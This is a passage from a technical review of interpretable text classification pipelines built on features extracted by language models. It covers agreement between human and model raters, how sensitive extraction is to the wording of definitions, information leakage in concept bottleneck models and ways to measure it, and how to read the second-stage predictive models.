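| Mean | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.782 |

LFD and TBM tied on average, and each did better on five tasks, so the stricter screening did not reduce accuracy relative to TBM. Both systems were much less accurate than the embeddings. A simpler model that picked out the most useful parts of the embedding averaged 0.790.

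LFD's lists have a median of 21.5 features, compared with 6 for TBM. Its second model is a collection of decision trees, whereas TBM's is a weighted sum. A reader can check each of LFD's 33 features for sports news, but can't easily work out how they combine into a prediction.

On sports news, TBM needed only two features. One of them, "mention of athlete or sports team", had a balanced accuracy of 0.972 by itself and a correlation of 0.94 with the label. Wang and colleagues see this feature as the language model's own classification with a different name. That seems too harsh, because a reader can find a team's name in an article, and the name is a sensible reason to call the article sports news. LFD's example of a final game score is the same kind of evidence, but narrower.

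A high correlation can mean that a feature restates the label or just that it predicts the label very well. Correlation can also miss features that restate the label. For sarcasm, TBM's six features included "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", and none had a correlation above 0.60. But when Wang and colleagues asked people how much each feature gave away the answer, four of the six got the worst possible rating. Someone has to read the definitions to detect this fault reliably.

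### What 232 human raters found

Wang and colleagues recruited 232 people through the survey platform Prolific for two checks. In one, 194 people applied the feature definitions from two tasks, one on sarcasm and one on science and technology news. At least three people rated each feature on the same 25 texts. The table shows the average kappa between two people, and the kappa between the people's majority answer and the language model's.

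| Task | Comparison | LFD | TBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | People and model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | People and model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People agreed with each other much more often about LFD's features than about TBM's, and their majority answers for LFD were close to the values the pipeline used. A person reviewing a disputed prediction would often give TBM's features different values than the model did.

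The other 38 people rated the features for all ten tasks on a scale from 1 (the feature is practically the answer) to 5 (it is independent of the answer). LFD had the better average on every task. The largest differences were 2.17 points for world news and 1.93 for sarcasm, two tasks on which TBM had been more accurate. Each task had only three or four raters, so the individual differences are imprecise, but all ten favor LFD.

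### How much of LFD's advantage comes from simple patterns?

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek agreed with an average kappa of 0.97 on LFD's features and about 0.20 on TBM's, none of which reached 0.70. This comparison is hard to interpret because LFD has features that search for a text pattern, and the same search always gives the same result. These features have a kappa of 1 by construction, whether or not the pattern captures anything interesting. They raise LFD's average, and TBM had none.

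LFD's meaning-based features are a better test of the screening. Five of them had enough human ratings on science and technology news. The two language models agreed on these five with an average kappa of 0.75, but pairs of people averaged only 0.39. For TBM's nine features on the same task, kappa was about 0.42 for the models and 0.45 for people. People therefore agreed slightly less about LFD's meaning-based features than about TBM's, so LFD's advantage in the human check on this task must come from its patterns.

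The result is what one would expect if the models share misreadings, though it rests on only five features and 25 texts. The screening keeps features on which two particular models agree, including those that both misread in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They raise their estimate of the inflation factor from 1.20 to between 1.30 and 1.45, and advise treating agreement between models on meaning-based features as an upper limit for agreement between people.

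Low agreement between people can have causes other than the model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of codebooks for language models, gives three possible causes for a mismatch between a model's labels and human labels: the model may have failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook may not cover the case, or the human label may be wrong. A kappa of 0.39 between people suggests that the definitions were unclear, the raters were careless, or both.

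The comparison with TBM has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both to propose TBM's features and to assign their values, whereas Ludan and colleagues had used GPT-4. LFD's features came from a newer reasoning model. TBM's features also did much better in Ludan and colleagues' human check on restaurant reviews.

None of TBM's features reached a kappa of 0.70 between the two language models, which is also odd. GPT-4o-mini's values for "mention of athlete or sports team" matched the true topic almost perfectly, and DeepSeek can presumably recognize athletes and teams about as well. Perhaps TBM's definitions allowed different answers in cases that hardly mattered for the prediction, but the study doesn't explain the low agreement.

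LFD's patterns can still be useful. Anyone can check, for example, whether a text contains a game score, without using a language model. The evidence supports using such patterns where they predict well enough, but it gives much less support for replacing human checks with agreement between two language models. LFD is also more expensive than TBM, costing $5 to $15 for 1,000 texts rather than $1 to $2, and it takes 3 to 10 hours.

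### Seven teachers check exam answers

In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) compared a pipeline's feature values with values assigned by better-qualified readers. Their system, AnalyticScore, grades short answers to exam questions. One question asks students to explain how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. GPT-4.1 reads the students' answers and lists 15 statements that occur in them. An invented example of such a statement is that pandas and koalas each eat mainly one plant. An extractor then rates every answer on every statement, giving 2 for a direct paraphrase, 1 for a partial paraphrase and 0 for none. A form of logistic regression turns these values into a grade.

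GPT-4.1 isn't given the grades when it writes the list of statements, so it is less likely to include something like "gives a good answer", which would restate the grade. Some of the statements will be the correct answer to part of the question, but a grade is supposed to depend on those. If a student objects, a teacher can check whether the answer contains the statement.

To test the values, the team chose 50 answer-statement pairs from each of three subject areas. Seven people with PhD-level training and teaching experience, two of them study authors, assigned values without seeing the model's. Their agreement was about 0.72 for science, 0.70 for informational texts and 0.68 for literature, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two readers. Researchers commonly treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

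The next table compares three extractors with the majority answer of the seven readers. The measure is a weighted kappa, in which confusing 0 with 2 counts four times as much as confusing neighboring values. The team trained the small Llama model to imitate 10,000 answers from o4-mini.

| Extractor | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
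| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

All three extractors came close to the readers' majority in science, but only the small model did in literature, even though it had learned from o4-mini, which did worst there. With 50 pairs per subject, a few answers can change these figures a lot, so the small model's lead may be luck. The published margins of error, at most two hundredths wide, look far too narrow for such a small sample.

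Overall kappa was 0.90, but agreement was much lower for the middle value, "partial paraphrase". The small model's F1 for this value was about 0.2 in every subject, compared with at least 0.9 for "no paraphrase". Kim, Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the category being vague and rare. The grading formula gives a partial paraphrase its own weight, so a student's grade can depend on the value that the extractor handles worst.

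### Does the extractor follow the definition or the name?

An extractor may ignore the written definition and rely on what the feature's name usually means. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this, because the definition and the name normally lead to the same answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated the two by giving each category another category's definition. For example, the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally", so a model that followed the definitions would label marches as rallies.

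They tested this on reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party platforms. Mistral 7B, a small model that can run locally, chose the category that matched the new definitions for 11% of the protest reports, 13% of the violence reports and 3% of the party-platform sentences. It chose the original category for 56%, 21% and 30%, respectively, and most of its remaining answers matched neither. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports but for none of the party-platform sentences.

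Training the models on labeled texts did not reliably help them follow the new definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on each of the three datasets, and all six trained models kept to the original categories more often than before. Only one followed the new definitions reliably more often, by 2 percentage points. Accuracy with the original definitions rose in every case, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that training made the models better at applying the codebook.

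Examples in the prompt were more effective than training. The models followed the new definitions far more often when the prompt included similar texts whose labels matched those definitions. A team that uses a common word in an unusual sense should therefore give the extractor examples that fit the definition.

The test is deliberately extreme. Nobody would define a rally as a march, and a model might reasonably treat such a definition as a mistake. In practice, a team is more likely to use a definition that differs from the usual one in some detail. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested this more realistic case on Claude Sonnet 5 and two recent open-weight models run locally, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The study used competing definitions of six concepts from published research. For example, one definition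 of a protest requires at least three participants, and another requires 50.

As a control, they paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. Replacing a definition with a competing one changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels on average, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and model, the competing definition had 1.8 to 7.0 times the effect of paraphrasing. In one text, about a dozen people protested outside a school. All three models counted this as a protest under the first definition but not under the second, and all three cited the second definition's minimum of 50 people.

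These models clearly used the definitions. This may still be consistent with the results of Mishra and colleagues, because they tested older models and used definitions that contradicted the names outright. A model may adjust a familiar concept to fit a definition but tend not to replace the concept altogether.

Even so, the newer models didn't apply the rules perfectly. One definition of assassination includes both successful and failed attempts, and a stricter definition includes only successful ones. Any text that meets the stricter definition must therefore meet the broader one. But when the models accepted a text under the stricter definition, they rejected it or left it undecided under the broader one 4.5% to 9.6% of the time.

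### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Mamaev and colleagues let the models answer that a text did not contain enough information. For protests, the models gave this answer for 9% to 63% of the texts, depending on the model and the definition. News reports often don't give the size of a crowd, so readers can't tell from those reports whether at least 50 people took part.

Many pipelines accept only yes or no, which hides cases where the text doesn't contain the answer. If the extractor records "no" whenever information is missing, the feature "at least 50 participants" partly measures how detailed the report is. An independent reader who records "yes" in those cases will disagree with the extractor, even though both have read the text correctly. The feature's definition should therefore state which value to assign when the information is missing.

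Missing information can also make the values unstable. In the fake news task, the texts were single sentences, and some definitions required facts about the outlet that published them. Claude Sonnet 5 received these sentences in batches of up to 50. For one definition, it marked nearly every sentence in four of the twelve batches as undecidable and answered "no" in the other eight. When the team repeated one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 answers changed to "no". The value for a sentence therefore depended on the batch and the run rather than its content.

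Batching doesn't always cause this problem. Pipal and colleagues gave models up to 1,000 tweets at a time and concluded that batching is safe within limits. Experts had labeled the tweets, which suggests that the tweets usually contained the information needed to answer the questions.

### Wording and context

Averaged over the six concepts, paraphrasing a definition changed about 8% of Gemma's answers and 9% of Qwen's. A pipeline normally uses one wording for all texts, so this doesn't make it treat two customers inconsistently. But the choice of wording is partly arbitrary, and an equally good wording would have produced a different value for roughly one text in eleven. Neither the feature's name nor its weight shows this sensitivity. A team can measure it by paraphrasing each definition and rerunning the extractor, without human labels.

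The prompt can matter much more when a question calls for judgment. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model which of two business ideas was more likely to succeed. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist rather than the company's founder changed the result by 85 percentage points. Rearranging the question's clauses without changing its meaning changed the result by 8 to 28 points relative to other versions, while replacing words with synonyms had no clear effect.

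These figures show that the model's answers can vary, but not how much they usually do, because they all come from a single pair of business ideas and the team ran the model at a temperature of 1 to expose variation. Changing the role also arguably changes the question, since an activist and a founder may define success differently. "More likely to succeed" is itself a prediction, so it would be a poor feature for the same reason as "at risk of death".

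One of Camuffo and colleagues' tests is more relevant to features that people would use. They added to the prompt that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the ideas, which shifted the answers by about 13 points compared with adding an unknown name. In a pipeline, such names would be in the texts themselves, so a fixed prompt would not remove their influence.

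## Can feature values carry information that their names do not mention?

A feature's value can carry information about the label that the feature's definition does not cover, which is a form of leakage. For example, suppose an extractor scores two complaint emails for the feature "mentions a deadline", and neither email mentions one. It gives the calm email a soft value of 0.05 and the angry one 0.20. Both values amount to "no", so a person who checked them against the emails would find no mistake. But if angry customers go to the regulator more often, the second model can learn to use the difference to detect anger. A reader can spot a feature that restates the label by reading its definition, but can't spot this leakage that way because it is only in the values.

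Suppose 100 customer emails mention no deadline. Fifty are calm and have a soft deadline value of 0.05, and 10 of the customers who wrote them go to the regulator. The other fifty are angry and have a value of 0.20, and 30 of those customers do. With hard values, all 100 emails have a 0, so a model that uses only this feature does best by predicting that nobody goes to the regulator, which is right for 60 customers. A decision tree trained on the soft values can predict "yes" above 0.1 and "no" otherwise, which is right for 70. Its rule would be "deadline value above 0.1", and a reader would not guess that it separates angry emails from calm ones.

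A logistic regression has less freedom. To match the true rates of 20% and 60%, it would need a weight of about 12 on the deadline feature, and it would then predict with near certainty that any customer who did set a deadline would go to the regulator. Unless that is true, the emails with deadlines keep the weight down. But a weighted sum can also use small differences between features. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the concept predictor rates "fur" slightly higher for cats and "tail" slightly higher for dogs, a large positive weight on one concept and a large negative weight on the other would separate the animals.

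### How researchers found leakage in image models

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a concept bottleneck model. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor learns from its output. In joint training, both learn together, so training pushes the concept predictor toward values that help predict the label as well as toward correct ones.

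Joint training therefore encourages leakage directly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on knee x-rays by giving each model only one of the ten clinical findings and comparing it with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same finding. The oracle's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. With the least informative finding, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. Adding the other nine findings only lowered the joint model's error to 0.42. Since the predicted findings worked so much better than the true ones, they must have carried information besides the findings themselves.

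The paper judged that the sequential models did about as well as the oracle, and concluded that joint training was what let information through. But in its figures the sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09, which already suggested that some information gets through without joint training.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that predicted concept values can carry information their names do not mention. They set out to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. They first trained a model to predict the concepts, without the odd/even labels, and then trained a second model to predict odd or even from the first model's probabilities. The second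 model was 69% accurate, although the true concept values would have allowed only 50%.

A concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it partly reflects where the image lies among all the other images. The values for "is a 4" were useful even though the concept predictor had never been shown a 4. They had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

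Even meaningless concepts can carry information that is useful for prediction. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a cut an image fell on. The table shows how accurately a second model used these concepts to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
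| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar model given all the pixels reached 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the middle column that hard values can leak too. This uses "leak" too broadly, since a hard value that correctly records which side of a cut an input falls on contains only what its definition covers. The column does show that a long list of yes/no features can predict well even when none of them is meaningful.

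Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects concepts. On bird photographs, a joint model trained with much more weight on species than on attributes identified species with 82.1% accuracy, but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of photographs. A model with hard values identified species with 79.5% accuracy and got all the attributes right in 68.0% of photographs. When they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard-value and independently trained models improved, while the sequential and joint models with soft values soon got worse. Correcting a soft value to 0 or 1 removes any other information it carried.

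Soft values gave slightly higher accuracy, but a model could achieve most of that gain without leakage. The ordinary hard-value model predicted each attribute separately, so it could not learn that some attributes exclude others. When Havasi and colleagues let each prediction depend on the earlier ones, species accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the model predicted every attribute correctly in 81.4% of photographs.

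### Measuring leakage takes the true values

High accuracy on a concept does not rule out leakage, because a value that predicts the concept may also encode other information (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). Several teams have therefore tried to measure this extra information.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the extracted values give about the label once the true values are known:

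I(label; extracted | true) = H(label | true) − H(label | extracted, true),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example of 100 emails, the true value is "no" for all of them and 40% of the customers go to the regulator, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. The soft values divide the emails into a group with a 20% rate and a group with a 60% rate, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.85 bits. The leakage is about 0.12 bits. On real data, a team would train one classifier on the true values and another on both sets of values, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels.

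Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a score based on features that should be nearly useless. They rank the k concepts by the correlation of their true values with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one simple classifier on the predicted values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the true values, and subtract the F1 scores:

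gap(ℓ) = F1(predicted, ℓ) − F1(true, ℓ).

The leakage score is the average gap, counting negative gaps as zero, rescaled to a maximum of 1. The score is high if the weakest concepts predict the label well only in their predicted form.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two more measures of leakage. One takes the information that a concept's predicted values give about the label and subtracts what the true values give. The other does the same subtraction for the information that a pair of concepts give about each other. One model scored almost zero on both because it predicted the label directly from the image, without using its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

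Comparing totals in this way can also miss leakage. Suppose an extractor overlooks many real deadlines but also responds to anger. Missing the deadlines makes its values less informative about the label, responding to anger makes them more informative, and the two effects may cancel out. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much information about the label the extracted values add to the true ones.

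All these measures require true concept values, which most text pipelines don't have. People would have to supply them by applying each feature's definition, and people make mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a deadline in the text that the extractor finds, the measure counts this real information as leakage. A feature such as novelty, on which competent readers disagree, may have no true value. The estimates also need a lot of data. Makonnen and colleagues validated theirs mainly on artificial datasets of 500 to 10,000 cases, and some results were negative, which is impossible for an amount of information.

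### What changes when nobody trains the extractor on the label

Using a prompted language model to extract features prevents the most direct form of leakage. The language model's parameters stay fixed while the second model learns, so training doesn't push its answer to, for example, a question about deadlines toward the label. This pipeline is sequential in Koh and colleagues' terms.

If software tries many questions or wordings and keeps those that improve predictions, it will favor any whose values happen to carry useful information that the feature names do not mention. This effect is much weaker when choosing among a few hundred questions than when adjusting millions of parameters.

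Soft values can leak information even without joint training, as Mahinpei and colleagues found. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels of image models so that the concepts lost their meaning. The accuracy of a model with hard values fell to about chance, while a "label-free" model stayed almost as accurate as before. Label-free models usually take their concept scores from a general-purpose model instead of human annotators. The paper attributes the label-free model's accuracy to class information in its continuous concept values.

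The evidence for text is less direct. CHiLL predicted better with soft values than with hard ones. Leakage would produce this gap, but so could legitimate uncertainty about whether a patient has a condition.

The other remaining route also affects hard values. An extractor reads the whole email before it answers, so its overall impression of the customer may influence its answer about one feature. For example, it might count "I trust I won't be waiting much longer" as a deadline in a furious email and as a pleasantry in a courteous one. Either answer is defensible, but the feature's "yes" values then partly track anger. A language model has also learned which properties tend to occur together, so it may fill in an unclear answer with what such a customer would typically write. Leaving the prediction task out of the extraction prompt removes one cue, though the model can often infer the task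 from the text and the questions.

Psychologists call this pattern in human raters the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in 12 language models that scored essays, measuring how strongly each model's ratings of different traits remained correlated after statistical adjustment. On a scale shared with human raters, the median model had a correlation of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. This is only indirect evidence about feature-extraction pipelines, because rating essay traits takes more judgment than answering a question about deadlines. The halo effect in people also complicates measures of leakage, because if human annotators let the same overall impression affect their answers, their "true" values will contain some of the information that the measures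 are supposed to detect.

Asking one question per call is the usual remedy for anchoring and a common precaution against halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopted it to guard against halo effects. But the extractor still reads the whole email in each call, so an angry tone can still affect its answers to questions that aren't about tone.

### Tests that a builder can run

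Four tests could help find leakage in a text pipeline without a full set of true values. Only the first has a close precedent in the text pipelines discussed so far.

| Test | Sign of possible leakage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to hard values | Accuracy drops | Tried on text in CHiLL, but to compare accuracy |
| Use a feature that should not predict the label | It predicts the label anyway | Tried on images and artificial data; a proposal for text |
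| Extract again from the quoted evidence alone | The value changes | A proposal |
| Edit the text | The value stays when its evidence is gone, or changes with the tone | A proposal, with one related experiment on text |

Switching to hard values removes the small differences between one "no" and another. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) showed this on artificial data where the concept was unrelated to the label. Accuracy was 86% with soft values and 50% with hard ones. But on data where real uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label, hard values removed that information too. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 52%, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove leakage.

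Lockhart and colleagues kept the uncertainty without the leakage. They ran the concept predictor many times with random parts of the network switched off, recorded a hard answer each time, and averaged the answers. Accuracy was 95% where uncertainty mattered and stayed at 50% where the concept was uninformative.

Copying this by sampling a language model's answer many times and averaging would bring the leakage back. At a temperature of 1, a model with a 0.20 probability of "yes" answers "yes" in about a fifth of the samples, so the average is about 0.20 again. A closer equivalent would be to word the question in several ways, take the most probable answer to each, and average those answers. The angry email would then get a 0 unless some wording raised the probability of "yes" above one half.

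A stricter test uses a feature that should not predict the label. The text equivalent of the missing 4s and 5s is a set of emails that people have confirmed mention no deadline. The builder trains a model to predict the label from the deadline value alone, using some of these emails, and tests it on the others. The true value is the same for every email, so the AUROC should be 0.5, but in the example of 100 emails it would be about 0.71. The test also works on hard values, where it detects wrong "yes" answers that correlate with the label. Using a feature that only seems irrelevant, such as whether the email mentions a pet, is less safe because pet owners might really complain more. The test can't show what information is leaking. The values may reflect anger, or phrases such as "as soon as possible", which fall outside the definition but are at least related to deadlines.

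Extracting a feature from the evidence alone takes two calls to the language model. The first quotes the sentence that supports its answer, and the second answers the question using only that sentence. If there is no quotation, the value is 0, so calm and angry emails without a deadline get the same value. The Korean stroke pipeline similarly had the model verify its answers against retrieved passages, to improve accuracy. Anger may still affect which sentence the first call quotes, because that call reads the whole email. The quoted sentence may also lack necessary context, such as what an abbreviation means. The method doesn't suit features that describe the whole text, such as its tone.

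In the last test, the builder changes the text and repeats the extraction. If the builder deletes the only sentence that contains a deadline, a "yes" should become a "no". If it doesn't, something else in the email was producing the answer. For an email without a deadline, the builder can rewrite the angry passages calmly and see whether the value falls from 0.20 toward 0.05. Camuffo and colleagues ran a related test with famous backers, but they asked which business idea would succeed, and a famous backer may be relevant to that. Rewriting has a similar problem, because a calmer version of "answer me now" may also be less of a deadline.

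### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage, usually treated as a fault to remove, can be useful because real feature lists are almost always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses the remaining features only for what their names describe can't reliably recognize reptiles. Extra information in those features' values can make up for the missing one. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier observed this in an artificial task whose label depended on three independent concepts. A model given the true values of two of them had an AUROC of 0.875, while a jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because their soft values also carried information about the third.

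Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign under two conditions. The model's internal values must contain the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in a part of those values that a person can change without destroying the rest. To encourage this, he penalizes predictions during training that are wrong even when every named concept is set to its true value.

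He tested the idea on bird photographs with 22 named concepts. One model also had 500 unnamed numbers through which other information could pass. It identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The named concepts were almost equally accurate in both models, and correcting them helped the leaky model more. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the penalty, 2.0 were the same.

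This is good evidence that leakage can occur without making corrections useless or distorting the named concepts. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence, because the leaky model's lead of almost 26 percentage points has to come from the unnamed numbers, and 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. A person who read only the five largest weights would miss much of what produced the prediction.

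Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage makes the explanation partial, but replies that with an incomplete feature list, a model's predictions can't be fully explained even without leakage. This doesn't distinguish between explaining why customers go to the regulator and explaining how the model predicts that they will. If a model uses only hard values for three features, those values may be a poor explanation of why customers go to the regulator, but the values and their weights fully explain how the model reached its prediction from them. With leakage, that second explanation is incomplete too. He also accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading correlations, with consequences for fairness and privacy. In a text pipeline, for example, the value for "mentions a deadline" could vary with how fluently a customer writes, and no reader of the feature list would know that fluency affected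 the result.

Soft values from a prompted extractor don't meet his conditions. The 0.20 for the angry email encodes both the answer about the deadline and the trace of anger, so a person who corrects it to 0 erases both. The proposed penalty wouldn't help, because it works by training the extractor, and a prompted model's parameters stay fixed.

A team that needs the extra accuracy can add the information openly. Havasi and colleagues gave their hard-value models a separate channel of unnamed features, which users could switch off when they needed a prediction based on the named concepts alone. They also estimated a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain:

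C = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and input).

A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing to the concepts, and a low score means that important concepts are missing. For text, Barlier and Skrlj's results with and without word counts and embeddings allow a similar but rougher comparison. They show how much accuracy depends on inputs other than the named features. A soft value that leaked extra information would have hidden this dependence.

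## What can be read from the second model?

After the extractor assigns its values, the rest of the pipeline is arithmetic that anyone can inspect. How much they learn from it depends on the type of second model and on what they want to know. A weight of 1.2 on "mentions a deadline" describes exactly how the pipeline uses the extractor's answers. But errors in the extractor can make the weight a poor guide to whether customers who set deadlines are more likely to go to the regulator.

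| Second model | What a reader gets exactly | What needs a further explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Each feature's contribution to every prediction | Nothing about the prediction itself |
| Rules or a small tree | The conditions that led to a prediction | Which features matter overall |
| Boosted trees | The prediction for any set of answers | How the features combined to produce it |
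| LICEM | Each feature's contribution for one text | Why the weights have those values for that text |
| Another language model | The prediction for a given prompt | Everything between the answers and the prediction |

### Weighted sums, rules and trees

In a logistic regression, a weight of 1.2 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by e^1.2, or about 3.3, whatever the other answers are. The effect on the probability depends on what the score would be without that feature. Mentioning a deadline raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.52 in the complaint example, but only from 0.007 to 0.022 for a customer whose score would otherwise be −5. To judge how much a feature matters across all customers, a reader also needs to know how often it occurs, because a large weight on a rare feature changes few predictions.

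A small decision tree or a short list of rules is just as exact, and it can express combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as "predict yes if the email mentions a deadline and cites a law". A reader can follow an email down the tree by checking one feature at each branch. The tree is a less reliable guide to which features matter in general. Training picks the feature that best separates the cases at each branch, so when two features are almost equally good, swapping a few training emails can change which one is picked and everything below it. A rule also doesn't show what would happen if someone acted on it, which is a problem for the "action rules" that Balek and colleagues derived.

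Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A person can follow a single tree, but not the sum of all of them. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) counts a linear model and a single decision tree as interpretable second models, but not XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

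Their results suggest that boosted trees gain little when there are few features. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, answer four yes/no questions about each restaurant review, and trained several second models on the same answers. Accuracy was 82.7% for both a linear model and boosted trees, and 84.0% for a single tree. The four answers have only 16 possible combinations, so a single tree can treat each one separately. Boosted trees make more sense with many numerical inputs, as in the credit models of Dai and colleagues.

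### What SHAP values add

Teams often explain boosted trees with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. The method starts from the average prediction for a comparison group, reveals the case's feature values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose a model predicts 60% for emails that both mention a deadline and cite a law, and 20% for all others. In the comparison group, half of the emails have each feature, independently of the other, so the average prediction is 30%. For an email with both features, revealing the deadline first raises the prediction to 40%, and revealing the law then raises it to 60%. In the opposite order, the law adds 10 points and the deadline adds 20. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 15 points, which add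 to the 30% average to give the prediction of 60%.

The sum is exact, but it doesn't show that this model requires both features. A model that starts from zero and adds 30 points for each feature would have the same SHAP values for this email. But for an email with only a deadline, it would predict 30%, while this model predicts 20%.

SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. If only 10% of the comparison emails cite a law, the deadline's share falls to 11 points and the law's rises to 27, although neither the model nor the email has changed. The results also depend on how the software fills in the values it hasn't revealed yet. If it uses values that are likely given the revealed ones, a feature the model never uses can get a nonzero SHAP value because it is correlated with one the model does use.

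When the features have hard values, software can examine any second model more directly by listing its prediction for every combination of answers. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 combinations, which is more than anyone would read, but the software can search them to determine exactly whether, for example, mentioning a deadline ever lowers the prediction.

### Weights that change with each text

LICEM, the model that De Santis and colleagues propose, computes a new set of weights for every text. In their example, a drug reviewer mentions a side effect but says that most other medications cause it too. A model with fixed weights predicts a negative review, because side effects usually count against a drug. LICEM gives the side effect a low weight in this review and predicts a positive one.

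Mixtral first turns the text into an embedding. Small neural networks then turn that into a separate embedding for each feature, and from these they compute the weights and the intercept. For each possible label i, the prediction is

σ(bᵢ(x) + wᵢ₁(x)f₁(x) + … + wᵢₘ(x)fₘ(x)).

This is the formula for logistic regression, except that the weights and the intercept depend on the text x. With more than two labels, a related function replaces σ. Training penalizes large weights and intercepts, which keeps the equations short and makes the model less likely to put the whole prediction into the intercept.

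The contributions add up exactly, so a reader can see that the side effect counted for little in this review. The reader can't see why, because that depends on neural networks that work with unnamed numbers. The reader also can't use the weights from one review to predict how the model will treat the next.

The next table shows how much of LICEM's accuracy depends on these changing weights. Both models in the table received the same feature values from Mixtral.

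| Task | Fixed weights | LICEM |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| Drug reviews | 47.4% | 65.9% |
| Bank queries, 77 intents | 7.9% | 89.3% |

Since the feature values are the same, LICEM's lead must come from information that reaches the prediction through the weights and intercepts, which accounts for more than 80 percentage points on bank queries. The equation for a bank query correctly sums named features, but the names explain very little of why the prediction is right. De Santis and colleagues found that LICEM responds strongly when someone changes a feature's value, and infer that leakage should affect it less. But a model can respond to its features and still rely heavily on the rest of the text.

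An earlier version of the system could also write a logical rule for each text. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diner who praised the food but felt rushed. The system predicted a positive review, with the rule "good food and not good service". When the diner also complained about noise, the system predicted a negative review, with the rule "good food and not good service and not good noise". The second review also meets the conditions of the first rule, so the first rule describes one prediction and can't be a general rule for recognizing positive reviews.

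### A language model that reads the features

A team can also ask another language model to make the prediction from the extracted answers. This model can use general knowledge to interpret an unusual combination of answers, and it doesn't need labeled examples. But it has no feature weights that a person could look up, and any reasons it writes may not match how it reached the prediction.

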